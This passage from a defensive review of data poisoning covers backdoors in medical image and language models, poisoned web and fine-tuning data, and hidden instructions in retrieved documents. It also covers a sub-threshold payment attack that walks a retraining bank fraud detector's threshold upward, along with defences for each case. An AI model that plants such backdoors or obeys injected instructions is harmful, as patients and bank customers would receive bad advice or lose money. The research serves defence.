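Images with the trigger did not form a separate group in these models. The researchers attribute this to the backdoor being partly in the prompt, which means the image features don't have to change as much. They warn that methods that cluster image features may therefore miss the backdoor, although they did not test this.

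Their repair method needs a small set of correctly labelled clean images. It trains a new prompt that helps the model classify those images well but differs as much as possible from the suspect prompt. In the best case, on X-rays of Covid patients, the trigger's success rate fell from 99.6% to 5.1%. With another model on the same X-rays, it fell only from 100% to 54.4%. In the weakest case, on tissue slides, it fell from 82% to 66.4%. Accuracy on ordinary images rose in most cases and never fell by more than about six percentage points.

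Some effect remains even though the new prompt was never trained on poisoned images. One possible reason is that the attacker tuned the noise to the underlying model, so the noise may mislead the model without a backdoor, which would make this evasion rather than poisoning.

Another method, *RPP* (2026), is designed for datasets where some classes are much larger than others, as is common in medicine. It comes with a proof that, under certain assumptions, it will detect any poisoned image whose trigger is above a calculated size. The proof doesn't cover smaller triggers, but these are less likely to work.

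### Voting among models trained on separate images

A hospital can also limit the damage from poisoned images without finding them by training models on separate parts of the data and taking a vote. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) assign each image to a part with a fixed formula that uses only that image, for example the sum of its pixel values, so adding an image never moves another image to a different part. Training must also be exactly repeatable, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model.

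The certificate follows from counting votes. Suppose n₁ models vote for the winning class and n₂ for the runner-up. Adding or deleting one image changes at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and the gap shrinks by two. After r changes, the winner has at least n₁ − r votes and the runner-up has at most n₂ + r. The winner is still ahead if:

n₁ − r > n₂ + r, which means r < (n₁ − n₂)/2

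A tie goes to whichever class comes first in a fixed order. The largest number of changes that certainly leaves the answer the same is therefore:

r = (n₁ − n₂ − t)/2, rounded down

Here t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would lose. With more than two classes, the hospital does the calculation for each rival class and uses the smallest result.

The hospital can calculate r from the models it has, even if some are poisoned. If the archive differs from a clean one by no more than r images, models trained on the clean archive would have given the same answer, though that answer could still be wrong. For backdoors, *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not fool models trained on clean data. Noise tuned to a particular model might not meet this condition.

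### What it takes to withstand 250 poisoned images

If an attacker adds 250 poisoned images to an archive, bringing the total to a million, the certificate must reach r = 250, so the winning class must lead by about 500 votes. Even if every model agrees, this takes about 500 models, each trained on about 2,000 images. If the models disagree, the hospital needs more of them, and each is trained on fewer images.

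Changing an existing image or its label can count as two changes, because it removes the old version from one part and adds the new version to another. This doubles the number of models needed.

| Vote | 250 images added | 250 images altered |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 500 models, 2,000 images each | 1,000 models, 1,000 images each |
| 80% to 20% | 830 models, 1,200 images each | 1,670 models, 600 images each |
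| 60% to 40% | 2,500 models, 400 images each | 5,000 models, 200 images each |

Most medical datasets are far smaller. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 10,000 to 50,000 images for specialised ones. Dividing such a dataset among 500 models would leave each with only 20 to 100.

Models trained on so few images are less accurate and disagree more, which weakens the certificate. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi got 70.2% accuracy with 50 models and could certify half the test images against nine changes. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 55.7% and they could certify half the images against only five changes. Handwritten digits are much easier to learn, so with 1,200 models they still got 95.9% accuracy and could certify half the images against 448 changes.

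A better voting scheme may not help much. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthened the certificates by using each image in several models. But according to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), partition-and-vote methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the paper's conjecture is true and the models learn as much as possible from few examples. Finding models that need fewer labelled images is probably more promising.

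### Stronger certificates against false labels

The problem is much easier if staff can change labels but cannot add or alter images. Each model can then learn features from the whole archive without its labels, and use only the labels in its own part. The hospital can also assign images to parts without looking at their labels, so that a false label affects one model instead of two. With this version, Levine and Feizi trained 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, kept 89% accuracy, and certified half the test images against 392 false labels. Restricting who can add images could therefore make a useful certificate practical.

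The standard certificate assumes that one false label is enough to change a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many false labels each model can withstand. Suppose ten models agree and each would need 40 false labels to change its vote. An attacker has to change five votes to force a tie, which takes 200 false labels rather than the five that the standard certificate assumes.

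On CIFAR-10, ten models certified half of the correctly classified images against 219 false labels, compared with 173 for 1,000 models of the same kind. Levine and Feizi reached 392, though with different models, so the main gain is that the hospital trains ten models instead of a thousand. The calculation is exact for infinitely wide neural networks but approximate for real ones, and it doesn't cover added images.

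Voting may also protect better in practice than the certificates suggest, because the certificates assume the worst possible attack. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) compared a single language model with a vote among 20, after poisoning a tenth of the examples used to teach them which answers people prefer. The attack succeeded 9% to 47% of the time against the single model, depending on the attack's target and the settings, and at most 3% of the time against the vote. A vote among 20 classifiers can certify an answer against at most ten added images. A hospital that can afford only 20 models might still get useful protection against larger attacks, but without a proof.

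## Medical language models trained on web text and clinical notes

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It first learns from a huge collection of text, much of it from the web, during pretraining. Developers then usually fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as medical questions with good answers. Hospitals use language models to draft clinical notes, support triage and answer medical questions.

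An attacker needs access to a hospital's image archive to poison it, but may be able to poison a language model just by publishing a web page. Few hospitals can afford to pretrain their own language model, so most depend on one trained on text their staff will never see.

### False medical articles in The Pile

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text that developers often use to train language models. They chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile contains more than 14 million references to these topics, according to the news site TechSpot.

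Alber and colleagues sorted the sources in The Pile by whether anyone checks new material. They classed PubMed, the US government's index of medical research, as stable, and raw web pages, GitHub files and video subtitles as vulnerable. About 27.4% of the medical concepts came from unmoderated sources, according to a later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. The true exposure may be higher, because the researchers classed Wikipedia as stable but acknowledge that a false edit could get into the training data if someone made it just before a scheduled copy of the site.

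The researchers then had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write false medical articles, which cost less than $100 per 50,000 articles. They trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters, one on clean text and six on text in which false articles made up 0.5% or 1%. They also trained models with 4 billion parameters on about 105 billion tokens, with much less poisoned text.

To measure harm, the researchers gave each model short openings, such as a condition's name followed by "treatment" or "risks", and let it continue. Clinicians read hundreds of the resulting passages, from clean and poisoned models, and judged whether each could harm a patient. The models poisoned at 0.5% or 1% produced more harmful text on the targeted topics and, TechSpot reports, on medical topics the attack had not targeted.

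In the best-known result, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, using 2,000 articles. Harmful content increased by 4.8%, according to a passage of the paper quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. This probably means 4.8 percentage points. TechSpot puts the poisoned model's rate of harmful answers at just over 7%, so the clean model's rate would have been between 2% and 3%, roughly a third of that.

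Carew, a physician who summarised the study for other doctors, gives a P-value of 0.038, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. That is modest evidence for such a low threshold, and it comes from a single dataset and models much smaller than those in commercial use.

### Why medical benchmarks missed the poisoning

The poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on five medical benchmarks, including MedQA, which has 1,273 test questions from medical licensing exams, and PubMedQA, where the answer to each question is yes, no or maybe. The researchers calculated the probability that a model gave to each option and counted the most probable option as its answer, so the models didn't have to write anything.

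These tests cover all of medicine, while the poison concerned only a few topics. If ten MedQA questions touched on a poisoned topic and the poison turned all ten answers from right to wrong, the score would fall by 0.8 percentage points, which is within the random error for a test of that size. The multiple-choice format also hides occasional errors, because a model that writes something harmful 7% of the time may still give the correct option the highest probability. Small models may also have been close to guessing on exam questions, in which case their scores could not have fallen much.

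### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a database that stores each fact as a link between two concepts, such as "metformin – may treat – type 2 diabetes". Alber and colleagues use one to check what a model has written:

1. GPT-4, a larger OpenAI model, extracts each medical claim as two concepts and the relationship between them.
2. A small language model trained on PubMed searches turns each part of the claim into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the program finds the closest entries in the graph. This allows "lung cancer" to match "lung carcinoma".
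3. The program looks up whether the graph contains the matched claim.
4. If the original claim was a denial, such as "does not treat", the program reverses the result.
5. If any claim lacks support, the program flags the passage.

The graph, BIOS, comes from an automatic analysis of PubMed articles. The researchers used a reduced version with 21,706 concepts and 416,302 facts. The table shows how the check would treat four claims. The third is from the paper, and the others are invented.

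| Claim | In the graph? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Metformin treats type 2 diabetes | Yes | Accepted |
| Aspirin treats haemorrhagic stroke (bleeding in the brain) | No | Flagged |
| Aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke | No, but the claim is a denial | Accepted |
| A drug approved last month treats migraine | No | Flagged, although true |

The last claim shows that a gap in the graph can cause a false alarm. A gap can also make the check accept a false claim. If the graph doesn't record that a vaccine prevents a disease, the check will accept the claim that the vaccine doesn't prevent it. The check's accuracy therefore depends heavily on the choice of graph. The researchers also tried UMLS, a large medical vocabulary from the US National Institutes of Health, but it consists mostly of synonyms and contained only about 11% of the true claims.

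With BIOS, the check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, a measure called recall. Its precision, the share of flagged passages that really were harmful, was 80.3%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.803 × 0.919 / (0.803 + 0.919) = 0.857

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the precision as 81.3%, but this would make the F1 score 86.3% instead of the published 85.7%. In the original paper, 81.3% is the recall for single claims, so the review's figure is probably a copying error.

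### False alarms in ordinary use

The check's precision of 80.3% does not show that false alarms are rare, because precision depends on how many of the passages are harmful. Alber and colleagues also report that the check was right about 78.1% of passages overall. Together, the three figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the check wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless ones.

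A hospital's model would produce far fewer harmful passages. The table compares the test with a hospital where 5% of passages are harmful, assuming the check has the same error rates in both.

| Out of 1,000 passages | In the test | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 657 | 46 |
| Harmful but missed | 58 | 4 |
| Harmless but flagged | 161 | 537 |
| Harmless and accepted | 124 | 413 |
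| Precision | 80% | 8% |

Clinicians who see 12 false alarms for every real one will soon start ignoring the alarms. The check would be more practical if the hospital applied it only to high-risk claims, such as which drugs are safe to take together, and showed the clinician the unsupported claim instead of blocking the whole answer.

The check still has a major advantage for hospitals because it works on any model's output and needs no access to the training data. According to NYU Langone, the hospital where the research team is based, it also runs on ordinary hardware. But the tested version sends text to GPT-4 to extract the claims. A hospital that can't send patient information to an outside company would need to use a local model for this step and measure the error rates again.

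Simpler remedies did not significantly reduce the harm. The researchers instructed a poisoned model to follow the best medical evidence, supplied it with relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuned another on 16,407 medical questions and answers. However, unlike commercial assistants, none of their models had learned to follow instructions, so the first two remedies might work better in practice.

### Whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters

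Alber and colleagues estimated that the same attack on Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles. They multiplied the number of articles by 20 because the training text was 20 times as large, which assumes that the poisoning rate determines whether an attack works.

An October 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute casts doubt on this assumption. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the rest on about 10 or 40. To create a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise, they added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training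 data in which random tokens followed the trigger.

The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but not reliably with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

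If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, a developer can't weaken it by adding clean text. Filtering also has to be very thorough. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents, a filter that removes 90% of them leaves 250, which was enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The attacker still has to get the documents into the training data, but this may be feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text that developers take from Wikipedia.

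The study does not show that 250 articles could teach a model a medical error. The trigger phrase was rare, so almost nothing else in the training data affected what the model learned to write after it. A false claim about vaccines competes with thousands of accurate articles, and the amount of accurate text may well affect whether the model learns the claim. Gibberish is also easier to teach than a plausible falsehood. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant complex behaviours, and that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for these or for larger models.

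The researchers also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. For medical misinformation, holding the number of false articles constant while increasing the amount of accurate text would settle the question, but nobody seems to have run that experiment.

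### Web text the hospital cannot inspect

A hospital can ask a vendor where its pretraining data came from, even though it can't search the data itself. In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a checklist in which developers choose text from reputable, moderated sources and document it, the hospital's IT security team verifies the documentation before the model goes into use, and a clinical governance committee tests the model. The checklist still needs testing in hospitals. Some laws and official guidance also require records of where data came from.

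The committee's tests should include realistic, multi-step cases, because Goh and colleagues expect a poisoned model's faulty reasoning to show up more in those than in exam questions. Their expectation is plausible for general misinformation, though they cite no test of it. A backdoor would stay hidden unless a case happened to contain its trigger.

A hospital can also have clinicians read the model's free-text answers on the topics it will handle. By a standard calculation, they would need to read about 300 answers from the suspect model and 300 from a clean one to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 2.4% to 7.2%. The hospital usually has no clean version of the same model, so it can compare several vendors' models instead, or decide in advance what rate of harmful answers it will accept.

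### Downloaded models

Hospitals often run models on their own computers because of privacy rules, and many start from a model they can download for free. Clinical researchers also tend to share their trained models, as *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) points out. Anyone can take such a model, fine-tune it on harmful examples and publish the result as an improved medical version.

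In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested this using notes from real intensive care patients. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 notes paired with either normal or harmful answers, then tested them on 200 other notes. The harmful answers advised against the Covid-19 vaccine or recommended an unsafe drug combination or unnecessary tests. The table shows how often two of the models made each recommendation.

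| Recommendation | GPT-4o, normal answers | GPT-4o, harmful answers | Llama 3.3, normal answers | Llama 3.3, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Unsafe drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

These models needed no trigger and gave plausible reasons for their advice. Their benchmark scores changed little. For example, GPT-4o scored 78.9% on MedQA after training on the harmful vaccine answers and 81.9% after training on the normal ones. A few differences on other benchmarks were too large for chance to easily explain, but a hospital that had only the poisoned model could not make these comparisons.

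Yang and colleagues looked for signs of tampering in the models themselves. Fine-tuning on harmful answers produced larger changes to Llama 3.3's parameters, but the size of the changes is hard to interpret without a clean model for comparison. Shrinking the largest changes cut the success rate of one attack from 100% to 72% and did less against others. Rewording the input before giving it to the model reduced the attacks' success rate by an average of about 43 percentage points for GPT-4o and 17 for Llama 3.3. When the attacker had also trained on reworded inputs, the reduction was about 10 points for GPT-4o and zero for Llama 3.3.

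Fine-tuning a downloaded model on clean data may not remove a backdoor. Goh and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived fine-tuning, training on human feedback, and training on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. The results for the language-switching backdoor were more encouraging. Clean training may therefore help, but a hospital shouldn't rely on it.

It is safer to download the model from its original developer and compare the file's cryptographic fingerprint with the published one. A match shows that nobody has changed the file since publication, but the developer's training data could still be poisoned. For a model that someone else has modified, Goh and colleagues recommend a full record of the changes and independent tests for backdoors.

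If the original model is available, the hospital can also give both versions the same patient notes and count how often each recommends particular drugs, vaccines and tests. Comparing unrelated models is less useful because, even before any attack, the share of patients for whom the vaccine was recommended ranged from 8% to 100% across models.

### Fine-tuning on the hospital's own notes

Some attacks are much harder for a member of staff, who may write only a small share of a hospital's notes, than for someone who publishes a poisoned model and can choose all its fine-tuning examples. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the models gave more harmful advice as the share of harmful examples rose, and for CT scans and X-rays the effect levelled off only at about 75%. They kept the total number of examples fixed, so their results can't show whether the number of harmful examples or their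 share was responsible.

A backdoor may need far fewer notes. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models to respond to a trigger, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. They cite an earlier experiment in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. One person could write that many notes. Clinicians also often copy text from one note to the next, so a single false sentence could spread without further effort from the attacker.

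The hospital has more control at this stage than at any earlier one, because it chooses the notes. It can record which system and period each note came from, as Goh and colleagues advise, and who wrote it. It can also remove copied passages, limit how many notes come from one author, and have a clinician review a sample. Checking the data isn't enough on its own. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that one kind of poison, whose effect depended on its share of the data, survived 11 data-level defences. The paper recommends also inspecting the model's internals and auditing the model after training.

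If the hospital saves a copy of the model before each round of fine-tuning, it can compare the new version with that copy on patient notes, and go back to the copy if the new version turns out to be poisoned.

### Clinicians' feedback

Many assistants ask users to rate or correct their answers, and developers can use this feedback for further training. Souly and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers planted backdoors by poisoning such ratings. An attacker with a clinician's account could do the same, and so could a patient if the hospital offers a public chatbot.

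A hospital that buys its assistant can ask whether the vendor trains on users' feedback, and whether feedback from other customers affects the model it receives. The hospital may be able to opt out of training on its own users' feedback, but it probably can't opt out of the effects of other customers' feedback.

If the hospital trains the model itself, it can require logins and cap each account's influence, as Bursztein recommends for spam reports. It can also have a second clinician approve corrections before they enter the training data. Voting among models trained on separate parts of the feedback also gives some protection, but running 20 language models for every question would be expensive.

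### Documents retrieved at answer time

Many AI medical assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents for each question and give the results to the model along with the question. A false document in the collection can change the answer without changing the model. This isn't data poisoning in the strict sense, because the model isn't trained on the document, and deleting the document removes the effect. But the attacker may not need to wait for the next round of training before the false document affects answers.

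Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, tested such an attack on models that answer questions about chest X-rays by drawing on a collection of similar X-rays and their reports. They assumed the attacker could add to the collection but could not access the model. In one test, adding false images and reports together reduced a model's F1 score from 58.0 to 47.1. False reports alone reduced it to 53.7, while false images alone did no harm.

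The retrieved text can also contain hidden instructions that the model follows. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026), this is often a more pressing risk than data poisoning for assistants that retrieve documents or take actions. Even an ordinary mistake in a patient's record can cause harm. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* (2026) reports a study in which nine leading models could repeat false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes.

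The hospital can act on this risk without the vendor's help if it manages the collection. It can restrict who adds documents, keep imported records and web pages separate from approved guidelines, and show the clinician the source of each statement. It can also log the documents used for each answer, so that staff can find the affected patients if a document proves false.

Goh and colleagues recommend screening imported notes and web pages for hidden instructions and requiring a clinician's approval before the assistant changes a record or makes a referral. This approval only helps if the clinician has time to check the patient's chart, because a poisoned model can give convincing reasons for bad advice.

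## Bank fraud detectors that retrain on their own decisions

Banks use classifiers to decide which payments to let through and which to hold for an analyst. Fraudsters keep changing their methods, so banks retrain these detectors regularly on recent payments. Analysts have time to check only some of the flagged payments. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that a bank discovers fraud among the unchecked payments mainly when customers report a payment they didn't make. A fraudulent payment that the detector accepts can therefore enter the next training set labeled as genuine. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) warned that training a security model on its own predictions may open it to poisoning in this way.

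### How one accepted fraud leads to a larger one

A hypothetical detector checks only payments to recipients the customer has never paid, and flags any above a threshold. Each retraining sets the threshold halfway between the largest payment labelled genuine and the smallest labelled fraud. A fraudster who controls a customer's account sends slightly less than the threshold each time.

| | Largest genuine | Smallest fraud | Threshold | Fraudster's payment |
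|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | €400 | €1,000 | €700 | €690 |
| After first retraining | €690 | €1,000 | €845 | €840 |
| After second retraining | €840 | €1,000 | €920 | €910 |

The detector accepts all three payments, although it would have flagged the last two at the start. A real detector uses many features, but accepted frauds can shift its boundary in the same direction.

The fraudster can choose the amount and time of a payment, but the bank sets its label. The fraudster also cannot edit most of the model's inputs, because the bank calculates them from the customer's history. One example is the total sent to the same recipient in the past 30 days. To get past the detector, the fraudster needs a series of payments that makes all these inputs look normal.

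The same totals create a second, faster loop because an accepted fraud becomes part of the customer's history at once. Another payment to the same account then no longer counts as a payment to a new recipient, even if the bank hasn't yet retrained the detector.

### An experiment on an Italian bank's payments

Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, tested this kind of attack on two sets of real transfers from an Italian bank, 583,920 from 2012–13 and 470,950 from 2014–15. Experts had checked by hand that all of these were genuine, so the researchers added frauds, nearly all artificial, until fraud made up about 1% of payments.

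The researchers trained six detectors on the newer data: logistic regression, a random forest, XGBoost, a neural network, a support vector machine (SVM), and an active-learning model that combined the random forest with a network that looks for unusual payments. Each simulated attack lasted two months and targeted thirty customers, while the bank retrained its detector every one or two weeks. The fraudster trained a substitute detector on the older data and tested each fraud on it first. The table shows the range of results across the six models and three attack strategies when the bank retrained every two weeks.

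| What the fraudster knew | Victims protected | Average amount stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Victims' past payments | 54–91% | €41,995–€349,876 |
| Also the model's features and retraining dates | 53–90% | €50,892–€388,342 |
| Everything about the detector | 0% | €213,026–€1,029,231 |

A victim counts as protected once the detector flags a fraud against them, because the bank then puts the account on hold. The detection rates of 55% to 91% in the paper's summary, for the less informed attacks, are the share of victims protected in this way. The fraudster could still steal a lot of money from the remaining victims. The amount stolen depended heavily on the detection model. With the same strategy and the least knowledge, the fraudster stole €65,107 when the bank used a random forest and €349,876 when it used an SVM.

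Real losses might be lower, because the simulation assumes that no customer notices the missing money. The fraudster also had data from the same bank and could watch the victims' payments. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) points out that fewer criminals can carry out attacks that require such access.

*Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) goes further and treats poisoning fraud detectors as inefficient because they train on so much data. The Italian results are evidence against this. When the fraudster had limited knowledge, only about 55 to 114 of some 475,000 payments were accepted frauds, and each earned money as well as poisoning the data.

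But Paladini and colleagues report no comparison with a detector that never retrains, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from poisoning. The first frauds only evaded the detector, and the fraudster planned to raise the amounts in any case.

### Why removing outliers and cleaning labels fail

The fraudster imitates each victim's usual payments, so the poisoned records are not outliers. Paladini and colleagues tried two outlier detectors, and neither helped consistently. Depending on the model, average losses to a fraudster with limited knowledge ranged from 32% lower to 46% higher than with no defence. The researchers attributed these differences mostly to which customers the fraudster happened to pick.

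Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that TRIM has the same weakness against stealthy poison. The harm here is also limited to thirty of the bank's 58,508 customers, so the detector's overall accuracy may hardly change.

Label-cleaning methods usually assume that an attacker has changed the labels of some records. Here the bank's own detector assigns the wrong label. Checking that label with the same detector would repeat the mistake, and comparing it with the labels of similar payments would not help much, because most of those payments are genuine.

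### Training on artificial frauds

Paladini and colleagues propose showing the detector imitations of such frauds before a real one arrives:

1. Train the detector as usual, including any artificial frauds from earlier rounds.
2. Pick recent genuine payments at random. Keep the amount and time, but change details such as the recipient's account and the internet connection.
3. Recalculate the features that depend on the customer's history, and run the altered payments through the detector.
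4. Discard the ones it flags. Put the ones it misses into the training data in place of the originals, with the label "fraud".
5. Train the detector again.

In one case, the researchers changed a €3,100 payment to an Italian account into one for the same amount, at the same second, to a Spanish account through a different internet provider. This simulates a fraudster who can copy a customer's habits but still has to send the money elsewhere.

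In the invented example, the bank could take a customer's regular €600 rent payment and change the recipient to an unknown account. The original detector accepts the altered payment because €600 is below €700, so the bank adds it to the training data labelled as fraud. The threshold falls to €500, halfway between €400 and €600, and the detector now flags the fraudster's first payment of €690.

The next table shows how much the defence reduced the average amount stolen. The second column shows what share of all frauds in the training data were artificial. The researchers chose this share separately for each model.

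| Model | Artificial share | Fraudster knows past payments | Also features and dates | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 10% | 99% | 100% | 76% |
| Random forest | 30% | 93% | 83% | 70% |
| SVM | 50% | 91% | 86% | 73% |
| Logistic regression | 40% | 75% | 72% | 56% |
| Neural network | 20% | 57% | 65% | 35% |
| Active learning | 20% | 6% | 56% | 24% |

According to the paper's introduction, the defence reduced losses by 31.89% to 95.55% when it could not stop the attack completely and the fraudster had limited knowledge. In the detailed results, however, the 31.89% is an increase in losses, from one test of the active-learning model. For the other five models, the smallest reduction was 44.75%, and in five tests the fraudster stole nothing.

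The active-learning model had lost relatively little without the defence, so it had less to gain. Each result also averages only three runs with different victims, so chance may explain part of the increase.

Against a fully informed fraudster, the reduction was between 18.12% and 84.26%. The detector still protected none of the victims, but the fraudster found fewer payments the detector would accept. The fraudster still stole between €64,540 and €377,757.

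The defence works mainly by stopping the first fraud, and if that one gets through, later frauds are much harder to catch. In one SVM test, the amount stolen grew by an average of 256% a week with the defence and 83% without it, but the total stolen was 68% lower with the defence because the fraudster had fewer victims left. The method prevents much of the poisoning but does little to repair a detector that has already learned from accepted frauds. It also needs a clean initial training set.

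The same team designed both the attack and the defence, and the artificial frauds rest on the same assumptions about what a fraudster can control. A fraudster who doesn't fit those assumptions might do better against the defence.

### What the extra false alarms cost

In the invented example, lowering the threshold to €500 makes the detector also flag a genuine €550 payment to a new recipient. In the experiment, the defence increased the number of false alarms by between 13.37% and 82.72%, depending on the model. False alarms were already common before the defence, when the detectors wrongly flagged between 4.38% and 9.36% of genuine payments and only about one alert in every five to nine was a real fraud.

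The Italian bank's newer dataset contains roughly 3,000 payments a day. XGBoost's original false-alarm rate was about 5%, or 150 a day. Applying the smallest and largest increases to that figure gives 20 to 124 extra false alarms a day, or about 1,200 to 7,400 over two months.

With XGBoost, the defence saved an average of about €185,000 per attack against a fraudster who knew only the victims' past payments. If one such attack happened every two months, the defence would pay for itself as long as each extra false alarm cost less than about €150 at the lower false-alarm figure, or €25 at the higher one. With one attack every two years, these limits fall to about €13 and €2. A bank that expects few attacks may therefore find the defence too expensive, especially if each alarm takes an analyst several minutes and delays a customer's rent or wages.

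### Research since 2023

Most of the newer work concerns evasion, which is also the first step of the retraining attack. In *Adversarial Machine Learning for Robust Fraud Detection in Financial Systems*, Kapdi (2026) tested five kinds of fraud detector against ten kinds of altered input, and the detectors' performance collapsed. Adversarial training, which shows a model altered inputs with the correct labels, improved their performance significantly. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) found that this training reduced many of the effects of altered inputs but did not remove them entirely.

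Evidence that fraudsters do this has become stronger. For *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) worked with a leading online payment company that suffered large-scale attacks in January 2023. Fraudsters had falsified details of their payments to get past the company's detector, and its loss rate doubled that month. The researchers believe theirs is the first study to test a defence on real falsified payments.

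They argue that adversarial training gives only local protection, because a fraudster can make changes that are larger than, or different from, those in the training examples. Artificial frauds probably have the same weakness. Their own system uses fewer features and picks them partly at random, so a fraudster may falsify something that the detector then ignores. Over two months of real payments, its F1 score was on average 67.5% higher than those of older methods. This improvement should also reduce the number of frauds that enter the training data, although the study did not test poisoning.

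*Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) describes a fraud detector that learns only from accounts presumed legitimate. Mixing undetected fraud into the training data at its natural rate, between 0.8% and 1.9%, did little harm. At 5%, the detector's success against one type of camouflaged fraud fell from 80.5% to 68.2% on one dataset but rose slightly on another. Nobody had chosen these frauds to mislead the detector, so the result is reassuring about accidental contamination but offers little evidence about deliberate poisoning.

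*When AI Meets Wall Street* notes that many defences for financial AI have still been tested only in simplified ways, and that private data makes results hard to reproduce. Nobody outside the original research group seems to have tested artificial frauds as a defence against poisoning using another bank's payments.

### Waiting before using unconfirmed payments

A bank can also wait before training on a payment, so that the customer has time to report fraud. In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) measured how long this takes in a real card system. The system blocked only 1% of the affected cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. Some customers reported frauds weeks later.

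If a bank retrains every Sunday on all payments up to Saturday night, many of that week's frauds will still have the label "genuine". Waiting ten days before training on each payment would give customers' reports time to correct most of the labels they will ever correct. It would not help with frauds that nobody notices, which are also missing from the measured reporting delays. Ventura (2022), in *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, notes that malware can change what a victim sees in the browser, which could make a theft harder to spot.

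Some labels take much longer to arrive. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), confirming a suspected problem with a detector can take six months or more. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes 20 accounts flagged by a new detector on a payment platform. The platform later closed all of them, and its records indicated payment fraud. Many such accounts had lacked a fraud label only because the label was delayed.

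Waiting keeps recent payments out of the training data, although they are the best guide to new kinds of fraud, as *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2023) points out. But fraud labels usually arrive sooner than confirmation that a payment was genuine, according to *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024). A bank can therefore use confirmed frauds immediately and hold back only the payments it presumes to be genuine. The newest training data would then consist entirely of frauds, so the bank should check that the detector hasn't started to flag payments just because something about them is new, such as payments to a shop that has just opened.

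The bank also needs to keep unconfirmed payments from making a customer's history look safer. For example, it could treat a recipient as new until the first payment to them is ten days old. Otherwise, once the bank accepts a fraudulent payment, the detector immediately treats the recipient as familiar, however long the bank waits to retrain.

Retraining less often is a weaker measure, because the newest payments in each training set are still unconfirmed. Paladini and colleagues found little difference between retraining every week and every two weeks. The main exception was the neural network, against which a fully informed fraudster stole almost twice as much with weekly retraining. Ventura, however, found that a fraudster who only raised the amounts did particularly well against detectors that retrained every two weeks.

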